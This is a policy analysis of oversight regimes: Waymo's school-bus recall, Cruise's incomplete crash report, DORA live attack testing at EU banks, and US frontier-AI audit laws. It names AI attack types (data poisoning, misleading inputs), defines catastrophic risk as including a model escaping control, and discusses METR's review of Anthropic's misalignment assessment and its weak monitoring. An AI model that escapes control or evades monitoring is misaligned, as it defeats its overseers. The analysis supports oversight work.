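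Waymo had also noticed that its cars were passing buses more often. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

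The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. On 24 November Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would pause, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The recall put the cause, the remedy and the completion date on record, which later allowed NHTSA to separate the incidents before the fix from those after it.

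In another incident on 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 incidents by mid-January.

In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's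 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### What two quiet weeks prove

Suppose that violations occur independently of one another, at an average of 1.5 a week. The chance of seeing none in t weeks is

P(0) = e^(−1.5t).

If Waymo's update had done nothing, Austin would still have had about a 22% chance of one week without a violation and a 5% chance of two. If the update had only halved the rate, the chance of two weeks without a violation would have been about 22%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, to 0.15 violations a week or less, the district would need about 20 school weeks without a violation, which is more than half a school year.

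Five of the first 19 violations recorded in Austin happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. The district prematurely concluded that the updates were "clearly not working". Waymo was still installing the correction until 17 November, so the cars involved may have been running the old software. The violation on 1 December is much better evidence that the problem persisted after the update.

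The district's count of violations rose by five from 17 November to 14 January, a little over eight weeks. Schools close for about three of those weeks, at Thanksgiving and over the winter holidays. In the remaining five or so weeks, the old rate would have produced about eight violations, with a 19% chance of five or fewer. Ignoring the closures makes the improvement look clearer than it is, because the old rate would then have produced about 12 violations, with a chance of under 2% of five or fewer. The update may well have helped, but five violations in so short a time cannot establish that it did.

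### Miles, buses and school holidays

School weeks are only a rough measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for an error. The best measure is how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle. Miles driven are less useful, because a robotaxi can drive all night or all summer and rarely meet a school bus.

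If Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped buses a week and illegally passed an average of 1.5, and a larger fleet later met 3,000 a week and illegally passed three, the number of violations would have doubled while the error rate fell by a third. Parents might reasonably care more about the number of violations, since it determines how often children are in danger, but the error rate shows whether the software improved.

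NHTSA's observation that most incidents came after the fix has the same weakness. Imagine 20 violations in the 12 school weeks before an update and 25 in the 30 school weeks after it. More than half came after the update, but the weekly rate fell by half. People also search harder once they know about a problem, which raises the later count. NHTSA could correct for exposure with full answers from Waymo, but the public can't because it lacks both the number of encounters and the total number of incidents.

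Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March also calls for caution, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation depends on someone recording the violation and identifying the car.

Comparisons with human drivers also need to account for how often people and driverless cars encounter school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo, when it announced the recall, said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But human drivers also encountered far more buses. Even if Waymo is right, a recall makes sense because one update can remove a fault from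 thousands of cars at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

### When two events are the same error

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies.

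The result was the same as in the autumn, but this time the cause was a remote worker's wrong answer. Correcting how the car decides whether it is blocking a bus would not prevent that error. Waymo could fairly say that this event did not show a failure of the recall remedy, although the district could fairly object that Waymo had passed yet another bus.

A reviewer therefore needs to count errors by both outcome and cause. NHTSA demanded data on every case in which a Waymo passed a bus that was loading or unloading or had its stop arm out, and then asked for the cause of each. It is safer to start with the outcome, because a company that groups its errors only by cause can describe almost any recurrence as a new problem.

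To compare causes, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data from a new event through the corrected software. If the car still moves off because it calculates that it is blocking the bus, the original fault remains. If it moves off for another reason, the company has a second fault to find. If it stays stopped, the reviewer should check which software version the car was running during the event.

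Waymo's own figures suggested in December that the violations had more than one cause. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later. Austin had recorded 19 violations, the earliest from the first week of school in August, about a month before the faulty release was in wide use. Waymo's explanation therefore left out at least seven violations. Waymo may not yet have matched some of them to the fault, but the August ones are hard to explain that way.

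Waymo's later recalls raise the same question. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) recalled its software because of how the cars behaved around freeway construction zones, and it began returning to freeways on 25 June after updating the cars. On 30 November Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported a recall of all 4,488 vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes. Lanes are often closed for road works, so this could be the June fault again or a different one. The other recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. This sounds very similar to not staying stopped for a school bus, and it would be worth checking whether the two have a common cause.

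### What Cruise left out

NHTSA depends on companies for much of this evidence. The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows why this is risky. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise sent NHTSA a written report the next day, as the rules then required, and a fuller one ten days later. Both described the collision but left out the dragging. The omission made the crash look like one that a human driver had caused and the robotaxi could hardly have avoided. It also hid a fault that every Cruise car might repeat, because the software could respond to a collision by driving on with a person underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to correct the fault.

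California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The state's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and, after admitting that it had submitted a false report, a $500,000 criminal fine. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials over a poor internet connection, and had relied on it instead of describing the dragging aloud. By that account, the omission was partly due to bad judgement and poor coordination, but a careless report can hide a fault from a regulator just as a dishonest one can.

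NHTSA's demand to Waymo two years later would have closed this gap. For crashes, NHTSA asked for video from 30 seconds before contact until the car came to a final stop, including anything relevant to safety that happened after the collision. But the company still supplies the video, and a reliable review needs an independent source to check it against. In the school bus case, NHTSA could compare Waymo's account with recordings from cameras that Waymo did not control, and those recordings showed violations that Waymo's explanation did not cover. A reliable review also needs the company's data, because the district could not have known how many buses the cars had passed correctly.

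### Errors that nobody sees

Driverless cars make their mistakes in public. If a government agency's software wrongly refuses housing benefit to people with irregular incomes, there is no crash or video to reveal the error. Each person receives a letter, and many will assume that it is correct. A duty to report serious incidents does little good in such cases, as with hiring tools under the EU's AI Act.

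Appeals reveal only some of these errors. Suppose the software refuses 10,000 claims a year and 800 of those refusals, or 8%, are wrong. If one in 20 of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins, the agency sees 40 successful appeals and might report an error rate of 0.4%. If experienced officials instead reassessed a random sample of 500 refused claims without seeing the software's answer, they would find about 40 errors, giving an estimate of 8% with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.6% to 10.4%. Like the bus cameras in Austin, the random sample reveals errors that nobody has complained about.

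To trace those errors to a cause, a regulator would need records much like the ones NHTSA demanded from Waymo:

| NHTSA asked Waymo for | Equivalent for benefit decisions |
|---|---|
| Number of stopped school buses each car had met | Number of claims decided, including approvals, by type of claimant |
| Software version at the time of each incident | Version and settings behind each decision |
| Video from before and after the incident | The information the software had about the claimant, and what was missing |
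| An explanation of the car's decision | The rule or factors that led to the refusal |
| The part played by remote workers | Whether an official checked the decision, and whether they changed it |
| How Waymo first learned of each incident | Whether a complaint, an appeal or an internal check revealed the error |
| Every relevant change to the system, with its date | The same |

The agency has to create these records when it makes the decision, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later. It also has to keep them until after the deadline for appeals. The files contain a lot of sensitive information, so the regulator might keep full records only for refusals and a random sample of approvals, and only a count of the other approvals.

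Complaints remain useful for finding a pattern quickly. A refusal letter should state that software was involved, give the main reason, and include a reference number that links the complaint to the record of the decision. The regulator should receive complaints directly or get copies, and group them by cause. Someone should also test the complaint process from time to time, as the State Comptroller's staff did with New York City's information line.

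Advice charities and tenants' groups should be able to submit cases in bulk. They can compare many refusals, as Austin's school district could compare incidents across many buses, and may recognise a repeated error long before any single claimant could.

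## Attack-resistance tests at European banks

Large banks in the EU must hire people to break into their systems before criminals do. This requirement comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the security of financial firms' computer systems that has applied since January 2025.

### Two levels of testing

DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to test every system that supports a "critical or important" function at least once a year. Roughly, this means a function, such as making payments, whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or services. The testers must be independent but can be the firm's own staff. They can use methods such as automated scans for known weaknesses, source code reviews and attempts to break in.

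Firms that the authorities select face a much harder test, called "threat-led penetration testing", at least every three years. Skilled attackers target the live systems that customers use, and imitate the criminals or other groups most likely to attack that firm.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical standards for these tests. They cover banks whose failure could damage the wider financial system, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and some exchanges, clearing houses and large insurers. The authority can exempt a firm if its risks do not justify the test. It can also shorten or lengthen the interval between a particular firm's tests. The European Central Bank (ECB) is the authority for the largest euro-area banks.

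### How a live test runs

| Phase | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The bank chooses which functions to test, and its board and the authority approve the choice | Bank submits its choice within 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence | An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | The testers, or "red team", attack the live systems | At least 12 weeks |
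| Replay | Testers and defenders write reports and go through the attack together | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Remediation plan | The bank sets out how it will fix each weakness | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the reports |
| Attestation | The authority confirms that the bank ran the test as required | No fixed deadline |

Suppose the bank with the loan tool has to test its payments and lending. The intelligence firm discovers that staff passwords are for sale online and that a criminal gang has attacked similar banks. The bank then selects at least three scenarios, which together must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One may involve a threat nobody has yet seen. The testers receive specific targets, called flags, such as reaching the system that releases payments.

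Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's account. Without this help, they might spend all 12 weeks trying to get in and learn nothing about the defences further inside.

After the attack, the bank tells its defenders, the "blue team", that it was a test. The two teams replay the attack step by step and compare what the testers did with what the defenders noticed. They also test variations that the testers had no chance to try. For each weakness, the remediation plan must give the cause, the proposed repair and the staff responsible for the repair.

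### Who attacks and who knows

Banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must hire outsiders for every third test. Threat intelligence must always come from an outside firm.

An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such attacks and two more testers with at least two years each. Before the bank signs a contract, it must show the authority that the team qualifies.

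Only a small "control team" at the bank, its board, the testers, the intelligence firm and the authority know about the test in advance. Defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, so the result would be a poor measure of how well they protect the bank in an ordinary week. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) therefore calls for everyone involved to use a code name instead of the bank's name. If the secret gets out, the ECB may refuse the attestation.

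A bank chooses and pays its examiners, as companies do under the Digital Services Act. But the authority's test managers follow every phase of the test and receive weekly progress reports during the attack, which makes it harder for the bank to arrange an easy test. The bank also gains less from leniency, because the attestation does not depend on the result. It still has some reason to want a short list of weaknesses, since repairs cost money and its supervisors will read the findings.

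### When an AI system falls within scope

Neither DORA's articles on testing nor the technical standards mention AI, but an AI system is in scope if it supports a critical or important function. If a bank classifies lending as such a function, it must test its AI loan tool every year. A chatbot that only gives branch opening hours would probably be out of scope, unless it is connected to customers' accounts.

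The three-yearly test is more selective. It must cover "several or all" of the bank's critical functions, so the bank could leave lending out if it explains why and the authority accepts the explanation. Even if lending is in scope, the testers might not attack the loan tool itself. They could instead steal an employee's password and change a loan decision directly in the database. That would expose a serious weakness without testing how well the tool resists attempts to deceive it.

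Many banks rent their AI from another company. If a test covers the supplier's systems, the bank must ensure that the supplier takes part. When a test could harm the supplier's other customers, several banks can arrange a pooled test of the supplier that counts for each bank.

### Attacks named in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act names attacks that are specific to AI. Providers of high-risk systems such as the loan tool will have to guard against them where appropriate:

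- In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples from which a system learns.
- In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the provider uses to train the system.
- With misleading inputs, an attacker gives the system information designed to make it err.
- In a confidentiality attack, someone extracts information that the system should keep secret.

The AI Act places these duties on the provider that develops the loan tool, while DORA places them on the bank that uses it. Only DORA's duties apply so far.

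Someone may be able to mislead the loan tool through the application form, without breaking into any system. A test that concentrates on stolen passwords and networks could miss this, and so could an accuracy test that uses only honest applicants' forms. The bank could include deception of the tool as a test scenario, but the technical standards do not require this.

### What a test without a break-in shows

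Most of the other checks estimate how a system performs on typical cases. An attacker searches for the worst case. Suppose that the loan tool handles 99.9% of possible forms correctly, which would be an excellent result in an accuracy test. Someone who submits 3,000 forms chosen at random has a chance of

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of finding at least one that the tool gets wrong. An attacker who learns from each attempt will usually need far fewer. Defences that withstand a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. A fixed question bank, like the one in China's national standard, therefore cannot replace a live opponent.

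A red team that reaches a target proves that a way in exists, but a failed attempt shows only that this team did not succeed with the budget and time it had. Because the testers' attempts are not a random sample of future attacks, the failure also can't be turned into an estimate of risk with the rule that no errors in n cases still allow an error rate of about 3/n.

How much a failed attack should reassure the bank depends on how good the testers are. Let r be the probability, before the test, that a usable way in exists, and d the probability that the team finds it if it does. After a test that finds nothing, the probability that one exists is

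r(1 − d) / (r(1 − d) + 1 − r).

If r is 80% and d is 70%, the chance that the bank is still vulnerable is about 55%. With a team that finds 90% of such weaknesses, it falls to about 29%. Nobody knows d for a given team, and it will be lower for attack methods the team has never seen.

Leg-ups also affect what a result means. If the testers fail to get in for six weeks, are then given an employee's account as a leg-up, and reach the payment system two weeks later, the outer defences held for six weeks and the inner ones failed. The testers must report every leg-up, along with the targets they reached and missed. The defenders must record which steps they detected. A bank that lets intruders in but notices them within an hour may be safer than one that has kept intruders out only because no capable attacker has tried.

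The attestation lists the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and the documents the authority examined, but not the test's results. A bank can get the same attestation whether its testers reached every target or none, so it would be wrong to treat the document as a security certificate.

### What a robustness audit should specify

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) is a review that lists what auditors need to specify before they can judge an AI system's robustness. It contains 43 requirements derived from 74 studies, and one more added after a survey of practitioners. The list covers both deliberate attacks and accidental disturbances, such as blurred images.

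It starts with a precise claim. "The loan tool is secure" is too vague. An auditor could test whether the tool wrongly approves no more than 1% of a defined set of manipulated applications from someone who can see its decisions but not its code. Evidence about one kind of attack does not establish resistance to another. The table compares the main requirements with DORA's three-yearly test:

| What an audit should specify | DORA's three-yearly test |
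|---|---|
| The behaviour that must hold up, and under which attacks | The plan names functions, scenarios and targets, but need not make any claim about an AI model |
| What is in scope and what is not | The bank lists all critical functions and explains each omission |
| What the auditor can access | The testers report any help they received |
| What result is acceptable | No pass mark |
| Dependence on other companies' models, data and software | The bank identifies suppliers' systems, which the test can include |
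| When to reassess | At least every three years, with no automatic retest after an update or a new attack |

The bank tests do well on scope and record-keeping but are weaker on repeat testing. Owotogbe and colleagues want a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including the discovery of new attack methods. They also want auditors to retest each problem after the repair. Under DORA, the bank itself must check that it has fixed its weaknesses, and supervisors follow up on its repair plan, but the red team does not have to retest.

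The lack of a pass mark is easier to justify, because a bank that could fail would have more reason to narrow the test's scope or hire weak testers. The ECB also wants the test to be a learning experience as well as a tool for supervisors.

The survey gives the list only modest support. The researchers invited 1,720 people and received 128 usable responses, in which 81% of the ratings were favourable. But 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and items such as reporting an audit's limitations are easy to agree with. Nobody has yet tried the full list in real audits, so it is best used as a checklist for finding gaps in a planned test.

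### Live services, scarce testers and secret results

A live test can interrupt payments, crash a system, or lose or expose customers' data. The control team must assess these risks beforehand and can pause the test at any time with the test manager's agreement. The testers may not deliberately disrupt critical services or bribe or threaten staff. Afterwards they must remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

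Some attacks on AI would be hard to undo. If testers corrupted the data from which a live loan tool learns, the tool might keep treating real applicants wrongly after the test ended, and the bank might have to retrain it. Trying such attacks on a separate copy would be safer. DORA requires the three-yearly test to use live systems, but the bank could use a copy in its yearly tests.

Qualified testers can be hard to find. In exceptional circumstances, the European Commission allows a bank to hire testers who do not meet all the criteria, if the bank takes measures to offset the risk. The attestation is apparently supposed to disclose this, although the annex that lists its contents refers to a paragraph that does not exist. The criteria cover break-ins, deception of staff and knowledge of the bank's business, but not machine learning, so a team could meet all of them and still have little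 idea how to attack a loan tool.

The results stay confidential because a detailed report would help real attackers. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from learning how often testers succeed or whether banks improve from one test to the next. Audits of large platforms have their faults, but they at least let researchers compare auditors.

Supervisors could publish totals from these tests without naming banks, as they already do for other bank reviews. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported in November that the ECB's latest supervisory review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. That was a general review, so its figures do not show how many banks would withstand a live attack. It would be more informative to publish the share of tests in which the red team reached a target and the typical time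 before defenders noticed.

### Every three years or more often

The tests are spaced far apart for practical reasons. If a bank uses all the time allowed, choosing the scope takes 26 weeks, the intelligence work about 4, the shortest permitted attack 12, the reports and replay 10, and the remediation plan 8. The total is 60 weeks, not counting the time officials need for approvals. If banks ran a full test every year, each test would begin before the last had ended, and the testers would find many of the same weaknesses because the bank had not had time to fix them. Yearly tests would also triple the demand for testers and the number of times banks put live services at risk.

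The case for testing more than once every three years is that banks' systems and the attacks on them change faster than that. If a new weakness is equally likely to appear at any time, it will exist for an average of 18 months before the next test when tests are held every three years, and six months when they are held yearly. The ordinary yearly tests will catch some of these weaknesses earlier, but they don't have to simulate a determined attacker.

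A bank that finished its last live test in early 2025 might not face another until 2028, but the ECB has been acting on a much shorter timescale. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported in May that the ECB wanted banks to repair their systems faster because of AI. In July it gave them until 31 October to close AI-related gaps in their cyber defences (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026). In early December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers from the authorities and for action on poor patching of security flaws by big technology companies.

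A full test every year would be too much for most banks, but three years is too long to leave an AI system without a serious simulated attack. Shorter tests in between would be better. A small team could spend two or three weeks on the loan tool alone after a major update, or when a new kind of attack becomes known. DORA already allows this, because the yearly tests must be "appropriate" and can include attempts to break in. Supervisors could say that, for AI systems in critical functions, an appropriate test includes the attacks named in the AI Act.

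They could also reward banks that do more than the minimum. The ECB currently does not take voluntary live tests into account when it schedules a bank's next compulsory one.

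## Yearly audits of frontier AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to hire an outside auditor every year. Each auditor will check whether the company obeys the state's rules on safety and disclosure, and above all whether it follows its own safety framework. Auditors will not have to test any system themselves, unlike the red teams that attack European banks. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require any company to hire one.

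### Which developers Illinois covers

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first to add a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois law, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

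A start-up with revenue of $300 million could therefore train a model far above the computing threshold without an audit. A rich company with better methods could also stay below the threshold, the same weakness that Guha and colleagues see in registers based on model size.

The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do one of the following:

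- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gave slightly wrong medical advice to a million people would fall outside this definition, however much harm it did in total.

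From 1 January 2027, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. It must renew the statement every year, and the state's emergency management agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. It doesn't have to describe any model, although the agency can ask for more information. The statements therefore form a register of companies, which is much less detailed than the register of models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023.

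### What the auditor checks

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor examines compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the company to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous, chooses safeguards and reviews them before a release, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from using its models internally.

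The same section contains several recurring duties, which the auditor also checks:

| Duty | When |
|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish and justify a material change to the framework | Within 30 days |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments and their results | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

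The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power.

Suppose a company's framework requires it to ask every new model 200 questions about making dangerous pathogens, and to add safeguards if the model answers at least 60% of them as well as an expert would. A new model scores 55%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test, recorded the score correctly and had the right person approve the release, and the company has complied if it did all three.

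The auditor does not have to repeat the test, ask whether 60% is a sensible limit, or judge whether the questions resemble what a terrorist would need to know. The 95% confidence interval for the score runs from about 48% to 62%, so the model's true rate could be above the limit. The auditor has to consider this only if the framework mentions uncertainty. The next year, the company could raise the limit to 70% if it published the change and a justification.

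A company that makes strict promises is therefore more likely to fail its audit than one that makes vague promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Auditors of large EU platforms had a similar problem when they measured the platforms against the platforms' own benchmarks.

The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could lead an Illinois auditor further into the substance. If a company announces that its new model poses little risk, an auditor checking this rule could ask what evidence supports the claim. But the rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so the auditor could finish the check without deciding whether the risk was low.

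There is still a good case for auditing compliance. Lawmakers would struggle to write a numerical safety limit that experts accepted and that stayed relevant for more than a year or two. A company in a hurry to release a model might quietly skip a test it had promised to run. An auditor with access to the company's records would have a good chance of noticing the omission, which the public would otherwise be very unlikely to discover.

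### Independence, access and redactions

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement linked to lenient reports in other industries. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an auditor may also sell the company advice. It also does not limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor.

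Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention access to the models themselves. An auditor could argue that running a model is necessary, but this would be hard to argue when the question is whether the company followed a procedure.

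Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Attorney General and the emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and the company can keep its redactions even when they ask for access to the report. The officials who enforce the law may therefore not see the most important passages. However, another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some.

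The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Under Illinois law, the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to have it audited, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### What a violation costs

Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches of these duties. A company that fails to have an audit, breaks its own framework or does not report a serious incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day.

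A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the law covers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that one thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost about the same, so a company might lose no money by skipping its first audit. Bad publicity and the higher penalty for a second violation are stronger deterrents. Under the Act, a bad report carries no automatic penalty and does not let the state block a model's release. But the Attorney General could use the report to decide what to investigate, because breaking the framework is itself a violation.

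### California's two laws on auditors

California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 regulates who may sell certain audits, and SB 813 creates an official mark of expertise that auditors can apply for.

Under CalMatters' text of *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An academic who tests a chatbot for a research paper would not have to register.

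To register, auditors submit a description of their services, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods. They don't have to pass an examination, and the register will state that a listing is not an endorsement. The law does impose rules of conduct:

- Auditors may not audit their own work or have a relationship with the company that would be expected to impair their independence.
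- Nobody may work on an audit after holding a job at the company with material responsibility for the audited matter in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job at the company during the audit.
- The report must state what the auditor did not assess and where evidence or access was missing.
- Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least 10 years.

The rule about missing evidence is especially useful because audits of large platforms show that it matters greatly whether auditors admit what evidence they lacked. Illinois requires disclosure only of the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed.

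An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job at the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law drops this restriction, so an auditor can give a company a favorable report and apply for a job there right afterward. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the law's rules on reports and independence. The agency can remove other auditors from the register for misconduct, but it refers complaints about accountants in good standing to the state accountancy board.

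SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI. According to GovBuddy's copy of *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish the criteria for recognition by 1 January 2028, after consulting working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. Once recognised, they must report every year on their methods and changes to their funding.

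The law explicitly does not require any company to hire such an organisation or be audited. Companies still have a modest reason to do so, because an audit under the new standards is relevant evidence if someone sues them over harm caused by their AI, though it does not settle the case. The Virginia General Assembly has also ordered a study of whether to create and license such organisations, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

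| Measure | Starts | What is compulsory | What is voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers must file and renew it yearly | |
| Illinois, audit | 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year | Whether the auditor tests the models |
| California, SB 813 | By 1 January 2028 | The state must publish criteria | Whether auditors apply and whether companies hire them |
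| California, AB 1405 | 1 January 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register | Whether a company has an audit, unless another law requires one |

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers but will not register the auditors. California will register AI auditors under AB 1405, though frontier developers there will not have to use them. An auditor who works only on Illinois compliance would apparently not need to register in California, because AB 1405 concerns audits under California law.

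### The White House deadlines

Six companies face an earlier deadline, which is not legally binding, under a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review whether it complies with the accord.

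A deadline for hiring an auditor does not determine what the auditor will examine or whether anyone outside the company will read the results, although monitoring model safety sounds broader than checking compliance with a framework.

Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets a company instead comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. A voluntary accord would presumably not qualify. Several bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law.

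### What METR could and could not confirm

An Illinois audit might not settle whether a developer is right about how dangerous its models are. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed that question.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It expects its safeguards to prevent catastrophic harm from several milder forms of misalignment.

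*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026) examined whether this argument supports Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers did not change any conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

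Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

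These judgements are consistent, but together they mean the reassuring one will soon be out of date. If the risk is low because the models cannot do enough damage, that reason weakens as models become more capable. A review of the July models is weak evidence about the next generation, while evidence that the training methods reliably prevent misalignment might still apply.

Anthropic could have passed an Illinois audit with the same report. If its framework required a risk assessment and the company carried one out as described, it would have complied, even if outside experts found the assessment unconvincing.

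METR has since gained far more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and that it could not veto the risk analysis they publish, according to Akinai's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Like Access* (2026), an article in Japanese.

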